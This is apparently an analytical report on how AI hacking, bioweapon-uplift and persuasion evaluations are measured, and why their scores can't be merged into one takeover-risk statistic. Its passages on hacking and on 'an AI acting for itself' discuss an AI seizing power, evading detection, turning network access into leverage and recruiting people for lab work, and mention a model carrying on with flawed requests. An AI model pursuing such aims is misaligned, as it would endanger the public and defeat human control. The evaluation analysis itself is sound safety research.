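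In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model succeeded in 100% of attempts at two groups of challenges, one on attacking networks and one on finding and exploiting software flaws. In a third group, on evading detection, it succeeded only 52% of the time, against 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It also failed to break into any fully hardened target. Difficulty evading detection may therefore limit AI hackers more than the ranges suggest, and an AI trying to take power would need to stay hidden for much longer than 15 hours.

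AISI switches off the models' safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the underlying ability. A criminal using the public version of a model would therefore get less out of it than the score implies. For a misaligned AI, the safeguards matter only while its developer controls the computers it runs on. Safeguards are also easy to remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, but warned that they might not match the big jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

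The tests also omit the initial break-in. AISI's earlier ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. In "Zero Energy", the models were supposed to break into outward-facing machines first, but a router that AISI had misconfigured let them reach protected internal services directly. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are therefore good evidence that it can find its way through a well-secured network, but weaker evidence that it could have got in from outside.

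Finally, a range ends when the model gains control, which would be only an early step for someone trying to seize power. The "Zero Energy" network is small, has no real users and runs entirely on the company's own computers, which AISI calls unusual today. Even if a real company's network were just as easy to enter, an AI would still have to turn its access into money, computing power or leverage over people while the owners tried to remove it. "Cooling Tower" goes a little further, since it involves industrial equipment, but its score doesn't measure what anyone could achieve by controlling that equipment. AISI said the "Zero Energy" results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models, but that rating is a policy threshold, and nobody knows how many such networks, or which ones, an AI would have to control before it could take over.

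### How the score depends on the computing budget

Testers limit how many tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write) a model can use on a challenge, and the limit affects its score. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular and published in March 2026, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from higher limits because they tended to lose track of what they were doing.

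AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the token budget thus adds about b percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so b would be about 5.4 points. A test with a low token limit can therefore make a capable model look weak. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because no success rate exceeds 100%.

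A fixed limit on computing can also make progress look slower than it is, because it hides more of each new model's ability than it did of the last one's. AISI later varied the budget across seven benchmarks, and The Decoder reports that success rates rose by as much as 25% and that newer models benefited most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues against reducing a model's ability to a single number, because this hides how much computing the testers allowed. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI models, suggests that a plain score is good enough when extra spending makes little difference, but that otherwise the measure must account for spending.

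The price of a given number of tokens also varies between models. In AISI's comparison of open-weight models, a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $85 and three in ten succeed, a success costs about $283. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again as more of the budget goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

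For an attacker who can retry without being caught, cost per success matters more than the success rate. A model that succeeds in three runs out of ten has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs (1 − 0.7¹⁰). On the test ranges, a failed run costs only money, but against a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next nine harder. Whether 3 in 10 is a good score therefore depends on the consequences of failure.

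Persuasion scores also depend on the limits placed on the AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the length and speed of human writing, its lead over coached debaters disappeared. There is no obvious way to convert a 14-minute conversation into a number of hacking tokens, so "the same budget" for both abilities has no clear meaning.

### When a test fills up

Evaluators call a test saturated once a model solves everything in it, and hacking tests now reach that point within months. According to The Decoder, all the leading models had fully solved AISI's basic tasks by February 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on another test, ExploitBench. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's set of single challenges on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

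AISI keeps that limit low partly to avoid saturation. Without it, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate time horizons, which express ability as the length of task that a model can complete. The limit makes it possible to compare models with one another, but the resulting time horizons understate what the models can do.

GPT-6.2 Astra completed "Zero Energy" in all 12 runs the first time AISI used it. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, with 95% confidence, but the larger uncertainty is about harder networks. The model might barely have managed this one, or it might be able to break into almost anything. Completion rates don't distinguish the two Astra models either, but time and cost do. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

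A score of zero is just as uninformative. Depending on the test, GPT-6 Astra is either far better than GPT-5.6 Sol or about the same. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on "Zero Energy" and GPT-6 Astra won every run. On Irregular's challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 94% and 100% at attacking networks, 85% and 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, and 51% and 52% at evasion. In Stevens's terms, these scores rank the two models but don't form an interval scale.

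### Novices with chatbots and agents

RAND, an American research institute, measured AI hacking ability as uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's performance. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier RAND experiment in which people attempted capture-the-flag hacking challenges. Some participants were novices and others had technical skills, including a few with a background in security. Those with AI used the leading chatbots of August 2025.

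The chatbots helped so little that the difference could have been due to chance. On the harder challenges, people almost never succeeded, even with AI and eight hours to work.

The RAND team then gave the same challenges to Sonnet and Opus 4.6 through Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

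Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, because they ran the agents themselves. A novice might choose the wrong target, misunderstand the result or give up during the installation. The models in the second test were also newer and worked as agents instead of answering questions in a chat, so the test can't show how much each change contributed.

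The challenges weren't always independent. One model built on progress that another model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. A test is repeatable only if the researchers clear away everything the previous model left behind.

With an agent this capable, uplift mostly measures the agent's own performance rather than how well people and AI work together. Suppose that a novice solves 2% of hard challenges alone and that an agent solves 100% with no useful help. The novice's uplift is 98 percentage points, almost the same as the agent's own success rate. An expert who could already solve 90% would gain only 10 points from the same agent. The agent's performance alone is more relevant to questions about AI takeover, and RAND obtained that result largely as a by-product of following up a study of human beginners.

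## How AI help with biological weapons is measured

Researchers can test hacking by having an AI break into a simulated company, but they can't stage a biological attack. To estimate how much AI would help with one, they ask models questions about laboratory work, have people write attack plans with and without AI, or watch beginners do harmless experiments with and without AI. These methods give very different impressions of similar models. AI outscores most virologists on written questions, yet the largest laboratory trial found no clear sign that AI helps beginners finish the work.

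### Questions about virology

The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which virology experts wrote and reviewed. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* uses it to track progress because the major AI companies already share it. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Answering them takes practical knowledge that is hard to find online. The test covers skills that a weapon-maker would need but not weapons themselves, because the writers left out explicitly hazardous material.

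According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it includes every correct statement and no others. Experts average about 22%, even with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any help except AI or colleagues.

That low figure doesn't mean that virologists know little virology. Suppose a question has seven statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then

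q⁷

Someone who judges 80% of statements correctly gets 21% of questions right, and someone who judges 92% correctly gets 56%. A model could therefore score more than twice as high as the experts while its accuracy on individual statements is only 12 percentage points higher.

METR notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. The later scores in the table come from TakeOverBench, Reflection and Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos 5.

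| Who answered | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | With pictures | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | With pictures | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | With pictures | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With pictures | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | With pictures | 47% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | With pictures | 56% |
| Virologists | Text only | 21.1% |
| Beam | Text only | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | Text only | 56.4% |

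The two versions aren't strictly comparable, because the text-only one leaves out 172 of the 279 questions. Still, open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, whose safeguards anyone can remove, now seem about as good at answering practical virology questions as the leading closed models were in spring 2026.

Mythos 5 scored slightly below Mythos Preview, although Anthropic found significant gains over that model across its chemical and biological tests as a whole. A flat score on this test is therefore poor evidence that ability has stopped growing. The expert average is also no longer a useful threshold, because every model in the table is far above it, though Anthropic still calls a score notable if it reaches that average. On a similar test about human pathogens, all 13 models in Reflection's comparison scored between 48% and 61%, above the expert reference of 31%.

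These scores measure how well a model answers when a virologist has phrased the question. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people without training could get the same knowledge from a model. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy worked on written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, did longer computer-based tasks. On the virology test, the novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, which was higher than the experts' score.

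Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across all eight sets of tasks (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high.

On one task, AI made no significant difference: people scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper that the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this paper already provided the help that people would otherwise have got from AI. If so, uplift depends on the resources available to people without AI, as well as on the model.

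### Plans on paper

In a planning trial, people pretend to be attackers and write a plan, and experts grade it. RAND published an early one in 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) recounts that RAND randomly gave some of its 15 teams the internet and others the internet plus a language model. The two groups' plans were about equally viable. If AI had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap between the groups at least as large as the one RAND found 64% of the time. But the models dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

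Anthropic has run a series of these trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of steps.

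Anthropic sums up such trials in a ratio:

uplift = average score with AI ÷ average score with the internet only

The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, and it dipped for Opus 4.6. Opus 4 had a ratio of 2.53 in a trial about acquiring a weapon, so the ratio depends on the task as well as the model.

A ratio of 1.97 means that plans written with AI received 1.97 times as many marks as plans written without it, not that an attacker with AI is 1.97 times as likely to succeed. The ratio also depends on what the graders decided to reward. Suppose that plans average 40 marks with AI and 22 without, a ratio of 1.82. If the graders added 20 easy marks that every plan received, the averages would be 60 and 42, and the ratio would fall to 1.43 although the plans hadn't changed. In Stevens's terms, marks don't form a ratio scale because a mark of zero isn't a true zero, so dividing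 one mark by another has no fixed meaning.

The ratio also has a ceiling. In the acquisition trial of Opus 4, people without AI scored 25%. If the top score was 100%, the ratio could not have exceeded four, but Anthropic had set a ratio of five as the level of serious concern.

Anthropic reports its ratios without error bars, which matters with groups this small. In a hypothetical trial with nine people in each group, average scores of 44 and 22 marks, and individual scores that typically vary by about 20 marks around the average, the ratio would be 2, but its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 1.0 to 3.9. If the real uncertainty is similar, the rise from 1.82 to 1.97 and a later dip might not reflect any difference between the models.

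Reflection's trial shows how much one participant can distort an average. Twenty novices without science backgrounds had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using another open-weight model, Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, a ratio of more than 16, but one person in the Kimi group scored 56. Without that person, the ratio would be less than 3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is too strong for a trial with 20 people and no internet-only group, and the one high score is hard to dismiss because an attack needs only one capable person.

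Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial at Amazon with an unreleased model and 527 novices, 139 of whom worked on biology. Some wrote a plan with AI from the start. Others wrote one using only a search engine, and some of them then revised their plans with AI. The experts who graded the plans didn't know which ones had been written or revised with AI.

The researchers counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Uplift for radiological weapons met this standard, but uplift for biological weapons did not and was the smallest among the four kinds of weapon tested. By the lowest of the experts' average estimates, the AI-assisted biology plans had a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. The standard is demanding, however, and a model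 that improved only new plans would have failed it.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic tested better-qualified people. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user, planned a catastrophic scenario. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, and the least help with acquiring and producing the agent. When scrutinized, every plan had a critical gap. Because the teams rated the AI's help themselves, the uplift result is closer to an opinion survey than to the earlier ratios.

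Anthropic also ran a harmless version of the exercise, in which six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, designed a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant specialist beat all three teams that had one. Anthropic suggests that AI cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but every team had Mythos 5, so the results don't show whether the specialists would have won without it.

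### Beginners at the bench

Someone who can write a good plan may not be able to carry it out. The research group Active Site ran the largest trial of the practical work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous requests, and 76 to use the internet alone.

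The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
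|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half, and the data would be compatible with either. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect, but its evidence against a moderate one is weak, because so few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

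The partial results tentatively suggest a moderate effect. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned result.

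Models that beat virologists on written tests helped so little partly because they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a beginner might not notice. Test questions also use expert vocabulary, while a novice may not know what to ask. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe. The AI group's trust in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks.

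Hong and colleagues say that earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work are rare and were either small or short. The results of one, a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten novices, slightly favoured AI, but the study was far too small to be conclusive.

Both the pilot and the Active Site trial used models that are now old. Hong and colleagues made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by providing the laboratory and materials and splitting the process into separate tasks. They also made it harder in some ways, since participants worked four hours a day, couldn't ask anyone for help and had to stop after eight weeks.

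### Why no test covers the whole attack

A cyber range lets researchers measure full-chain success, which means completing every step from start to harmful outcome. The biological equivalent would require somebody to make a weapon and release it. That would be a serious crime and a possible catastrophe, and a laboratory can't be reset like a computer network. Gupta and colleagues write that researchers "cannot and must not permit execution of attack plans", so experts have to guess whether a plan would work. Anthropic likewise can't check designs from Mythos 5 by experiment.

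Hacking researchers can also compare their tests with a steady stream of real break-ins, whereas there have been almost no large biological attacks. Gupta and colleagues used the success rate of known past attempts as a benchmark for the experts' estimates, but there are so few cases that one more success or failure could change that rate a lot. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a biological danger threshold from expected harm but could not, because of the same shortage of evidence.

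The results of these partial tests are hard to combine, partly because different people took them. The people who wrote Amazon's plans did no laboratory work, and Active Site's participants didn't have to write an attack plan. The chance of completing a step also depends on who reaches it. Someone capable enough to produce a sound plan is probably better than average at laboratory work, so multiplying the average chance that a plan is sound by the average chance that a novice completes the laboratory work could give the wrong answer even if both averages were exact.

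### When knowledge isn't the bottleneck

An attacker must both know what to do and be able to do it. Let K be the probability of having a sound plan and H the probability of carrying it out, given that the plan is sound. Then

probability of success = K × H

The formula shows when people are right to argue, as they often do, that better knowledge can't help much while physical work is the bottleneck. If K is already 0.9, because the person is trained or the information is easy to find, a perfect adviser raises the chance of success by only about a ninth. If K is 0.2 and AI raises it to 0.6, the chance of success triples, however small H is. But if H is 0.001, success is still very unlikely, because its chance rises only from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,700.

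A physical bottleneck keeps the probability of a successful attack low, but knowledge can still multiply that probability. A higher test score doesn't translate directly into a higher K, because a model could double its score on the virology test by getting better at questions that would never have stopped a real attacker.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to become about twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial gave a much stronger result, with AI making novices five times as successful. They evidently think an outbreak depends on much besides laboratory skill. Their judgement concerns a hypothetical result, but it is one of the few attempts to connect an uplift score to events outside the laboratory.

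H can change too. In the trial, people with AI got further at almost every step, which suggests that AI already raises H a little. Automation could raise it much more if robots did the bench work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists AI-run automated laboratories among its concerns, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply once models are connected to laboratory automation tools. These are reasons to expect the bottleneck to weaken, but they don't show how far it has. Participants in the Active Site trial did the bench work by hand. Repeating the trial but letting participants pass that work to a machine would be far more informative than asking another round of virology questions.

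Training is another way to raise H. The same review suggests that people with some university-level biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The Active Site trial tested only novices, so it could have missed the people AI helps most.

### An AI acting for itself

A novice can do physical work but lacks knowledge, while an AI acting alone would have much of the knowledge but almost no ability to do physical work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI working alone did better on most of the tests than novices using AI, which suggests that the novices limited its performance.

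The people who tested Mythos 5 often had to correct its work. They found its early plans too optimistic, and its protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them. It also tended to carry out a flawed request even after noticing the flaw. A human expert can catch such mistakes, but an AI acting alone would have to catch them itself, and an error in planning an experiment may not become apparent for weeks.

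It would also need someone or something to do the physical work. An AI can already arrange some physical work by paying for it. Reflection has put Beam in charge of a vending business in its New York office, where the model finds suppliers and organises deliveries within a spending limit, although a human must approve bank transfers. Running a secret laboratory would be much harder, because technicians asked to do something dangerous would have strong reasons to refuse, unlike a firm delivering to an office cafeteria.

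The Active Site trial gives a rough idea of what would happen if an AI could recruit only beginners. About 95% of participants failed, even though they were willing, had a laboratory and could consult the best models of the time. But they ran their own projects and asked AI for help when they wanted it. An AI running the project could look for trained people instead, and whether it found any would depend on its money and how persuasive it was. It could become much better at recruiting them without any change in its virology score or in how much it helps novices.

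## Why converting the three scores into one statistic fails

Persuasion results are measured in points of agreement, hacking results in completed runs, and biology results mostly in marks. Converting all three to one standard statistic is easy, but ranking the abilities by that statistic is meaningless.

### The scores as odds ratios

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An event with a probability of 60% has odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another:

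odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the success rate in the group of interest and p₀ is the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means the two groups do equally well.

For persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded 48% of the people who had opposed a position, while different groups of humans persuaded 24% to 34%. The AI's odds of success are 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or 0.92. The odds are 0.52 for the most successful human group and 0.32 for the least successful, so the odds ratio is 1.8 or 2.9, depending on which group the AI is compared with.

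For hacking, the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 by the first published count, which gives an odds ratio of 1.5 ÷ 0.25, or 6. AISI later counted 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, which lowers the ratio to 3.5. With only ten runs per model, the 95% confidence interval around 3.5 extends from about 0.5 to 22, so the two models might be equally good.

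The problem is worse for "Zero Energy". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none of its own, so calculating the odds ratio means dividing by zero, and it has no finite value. A common fix is to add 0.5 to every count of successes and failures, but the result then depends mostly on the number of runs. It would be 625 if GPT-5.6 Sol had also made 12 attempts, and 2,401 if both models had made 24 attempts with the same success rates.

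Converting the biology result into an odds ratio would require choosing a pass mark. In the trial behind the figure of 1.97, Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who had Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.8% of the marks, and those with only the internet averaged about half of that. These are average scores, but an odds ratio needs yes-or-no outcomes, as Higgins, Li and Deeks explain in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews.

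Anthropic's grading suggests a strict pass mark, because even a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. The experts using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, reports that the average was 4.3 in a later trial with Mythos Preview and that nobody in that trial produced a complete protocol. If nobody in either group passes, the odds ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

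Someone who ranked these numbers anyway would put hacking first and persuasion second, and would have to leave biology out.

### Three different questions

The persuasion ratio compares AI with human persuaders, and the hacking ratio compares one model with another. Any ratio from the biology trial would compare people who had AI with people who didn't, so it would measure how useful a model is to somebody else. The same AI could therefore score high on one of these ratios and low on another.

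The hacking ratio depends heavily on which rival model is used for comparison. Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives a ratio of 3.5 against GPT-5.5 but no finite ratio against Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished it. If every company released a model equally good at hacking, the ratio between any two would be 1, however dangerous they all were.

An odds ratio also hides the starting chance of success. A rise from 20% to 60% gives a ratio of 6, and so does a rise from 0.1% to about 0.6%. In the second case success is still very unlikely, so the AI remains far from the takeover threshold.

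### Changing the difficulty or the pass mark

There is a respectable argument for using odds ratios. Psychologists who design exams use a family of models called item response theory, and the simplest of these is

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = ability − difficulty

where p is the probability of a correct answer. If two models take the same test and we subtract one equation from the other, the difficulty cancels. The logarithm of the odds ratio is then just the difference in ability, and it would be the same on an easy test as on a hard one. Researchers have begun to use item response theory to check what AI tests measure, as in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covers 56 benchmarks and includes tests of safety.

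Actual hacking results are less neat. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. The odds ratios in the table are calculated from the success rates Irregular published.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
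| Elite | 0% | 0% | None |

The persuasion ratio against the least successful human group is 2.9. The hacking ratio is far higher than this on the easy challenges, slightly lower on the medium ones and slightly higher on the hard ones. Chance may explain part of the variation. The labels may also not reflect how difficult the challenges are for a model, since GPT-5.6 Sol did a little better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Either way, which ability ranks higher depends on the difficulty level used for the comparison.

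A pass mark has the same effect. Suppose ten people write plans with AI and score 95, 90, 75, 75, 70, 70, 60, 55, 45 and 35. Another ten work without it and score 92, 55, 50, 30, 30, 25, 20, 15, 15 and 8. These invented scores average 67 and 34, matching the ratio of 1.97.

The odds ratio for biology depends on the pass mark, even when the plans being scored are the same. With a pass mark of 50, eight people pass with AI and three without, so the odds ratio is 9.3 and biology moves above both hacking and persuasion. With a pass mark of 90, two pass with AI and one without, so the ratio drops to 2.25, which puts biology below hacking and inside the range for persuasion. With a pass mark of 96, nobody passes and the ratio is undefined.

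The persuasion figure also depends on a pass mark, though a less obvious one. Hackenburg and colleagues counted people who went from opposing a position to supporting it. The ratio would have been different if they had counted only people who still supported the position months later, or only those who acted on it.

### How the tests differ

The table lists the differences between the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AISI's "Zero Energy" range, and the Anthropic trial with Opus 4.5.

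| | Persuasion | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scored | People's stated agreement with a policy | Control of a simulated network | A written protocol |
| Unit | Points on a 0-to-100 scale, or share of opponents won over | Share of runs completed | Share of marks, reported as a ratio |
| Comparison group | Human persuaders, and a neutral chat | Another model | Experts with only the internet |
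| Ceiling | 100 points, so less room for people who already agree | 100% of runs, already reached | Full marks, which would give a ratio of about 2.9 |
| Response of opponents | Nobody argues the other side | Automated protection, but no defenders watching | None, because nobody carries out the plan |
| Time span | A 14-minute chat, with a follow-up after 5 to 10 months | 15.4 hours in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run | Four days |
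| Share of the full chain tested | One conversation, without any action that follows | From entering a network to controlling it | Planning only |

Converting the scores changes only the second row. It can't correct for the missing opponents, for example, and there is no reason to think they would reduce all three scores equally. A security team might stop a hacker completely, while a rival campaigner might only halve the effect of a persuasive chatbot.

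Ceilings also distort the comparison more than the table suggests, because models reach them at different times on different tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models mostly scored below human experts on public multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023, then quickly approached perfect scores. When two models both score close to 100%, a handful of badly written questions can determine the odds ratio between them.

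### Whether a test measures what it should

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. They needed the idea because personality, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. AI researchers have the same problem when they try to measure abilities such as reasoning and persuasion.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The benchmarks came from academic conferences up to 2024, so these percentages may not hold for tests of dangerous abilities. Bean and colleagues also recommend splitting a broad ability into parts and measuring each separately, which applies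 directly here because a single statistic would instead combine three broad abilities.

To find where a measurement goes wrong, *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) separates a loose idea, a precise version of that idea, the instrument that measures the precise version, and the resulting numbers. For persuasion, the loose idea might be getting people to do what the AI wants. The precise version is changing what strangers say about British policy, the instrument is a set of rating scales, and the number is about 13 points. Narrowing the loose idea to the precise version leaves out most of what matters for takeover. An odds ratio only expresses the final number in another form, so it can't restore what was left out.

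Converting hacking scores loses less information, because the model carries out an actual intrusion during the test. However, Anterola and colleagues caution that results from a cyber range don't directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) suggests checking whether a test covers the whole ability and whether its scores track some outcome outside the test. That outcome could be votes or sales for persuasion and real break-ins for hacking, but there is almost nothing to use for biology.

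A good test should also agree with other tests of the same ability, but tests of persuasion may not. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. In that work, information-dense conversations, which changed opinions most in Hackenburg and colleagues' own experiments, were less effective at getting people to take political action. Their donation experiment points the other way, since AI beat the canvassers at both raising money and changing minds. But if the earlier finding holds up, "persuasion" refers to at least two abilities, and a single score could not describe both.

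Whether some features of a test count as flaws depends on what the test is meant to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through fluency or wordiness without improving the skill being tested. The AI in the persuasion experiments won largely by making more claims. That would be a serious flaw in a test of how good its arguments are, but it matters less in a test of its influence, because an AI could be just as wordy outside the laboratory.

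Another approach is to combine many imperfect tests and estimate the ability behind them, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends. This could measure hacking much better than any single cyber range. It wouldn't make hacking comparable with persuasion, because each scale's zero and unit would depend on the tests used to build it. A model could score two units above average on both scales without being equally close to any real-world outcome in the two areas.

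These differences are easy to miss because a converted opponent, a finished run and a passed plan are all called successes. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a shared noun can make studies of different things look like steps in one argument. For example, sellers of legal research software called their tools free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later study found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. Reynolds argues more generally that two well-supported steps don't add up to a well-supported conclusion unless the first establishes what the second assumes. A finished run on a range, for instance, establishes much less than an argument about takeover usually assumes.

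### The reply from medicine and education

Medicine and education seem to do what these objections rule out. Researchers in both fields routinely combine results in different units, often with the standardized mean difference:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If a treatment improves scores by 10 points and the standard deviation is 20, d is 0.5. Under some assumptions about the shape of the data, statisticians can convert an odds ratio to d by multiplying its natural logarithm by about 0.55. The hacking ratio of 6 becomes a d of 1.0, and the higher persuasion ratio becomes a d of 0.6.

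This works well when several trials have measured the same thing in different ways. If one antidepressant trial uses a 52-point depression questionnaire and another uses a 63-point one, d lets researchers pool the results. The patients and comparison treatments should also be similar. Several experiments on policy opinions could meet these conditions if they had similar participants and used a neutral conversation as the control.

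Some researchers and governments have ranked quite different teaching methods by their standardized effects, and criticism of those rankings is a warning against doing the same with AI capabilities. The education researcher Simpson argues in *The misdirection of public policy* that the rankings rest on false assumptions. In *Princesses are bigger than Elephants*, Simpson calls it a category error to treat an effect size as a property of the teaching method, since it also depends on the participants, the test and the comparison group.

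The same applies to AI persuasion. A 13-point shift gives a d of 0.5 if people's ratings have a standard deviation of 26. If the researchers recruited people with more similar opinions and the standard deviation fell to 13, the same shift would give a d of 1.0. The standard deviation also measures something different in each field. In persuasion it measures variation among audience members, in a hacking test variation among runs of one model, and in a planning trial variation among the people writing the plans.

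Health economists sometimes compare treatments as different as hip replacements and heart drugs by estimating how many years of healthy life each adds. This works because both treatments affect an outcome that patients care about, and it requires evidence connecting each treatment to that outcome. For takeover, the corresponding outcome would be the probability of gaining power, and none of the three scores comes with evidence connecting it to that probability.

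### Which obstacles better experiments could remove

Some of the differences in the table come from choices that researchers could change. Critics commonly faulted persuasion experiments for short follow-up until Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again months later. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges. More runs would narrow the confidence intervals.

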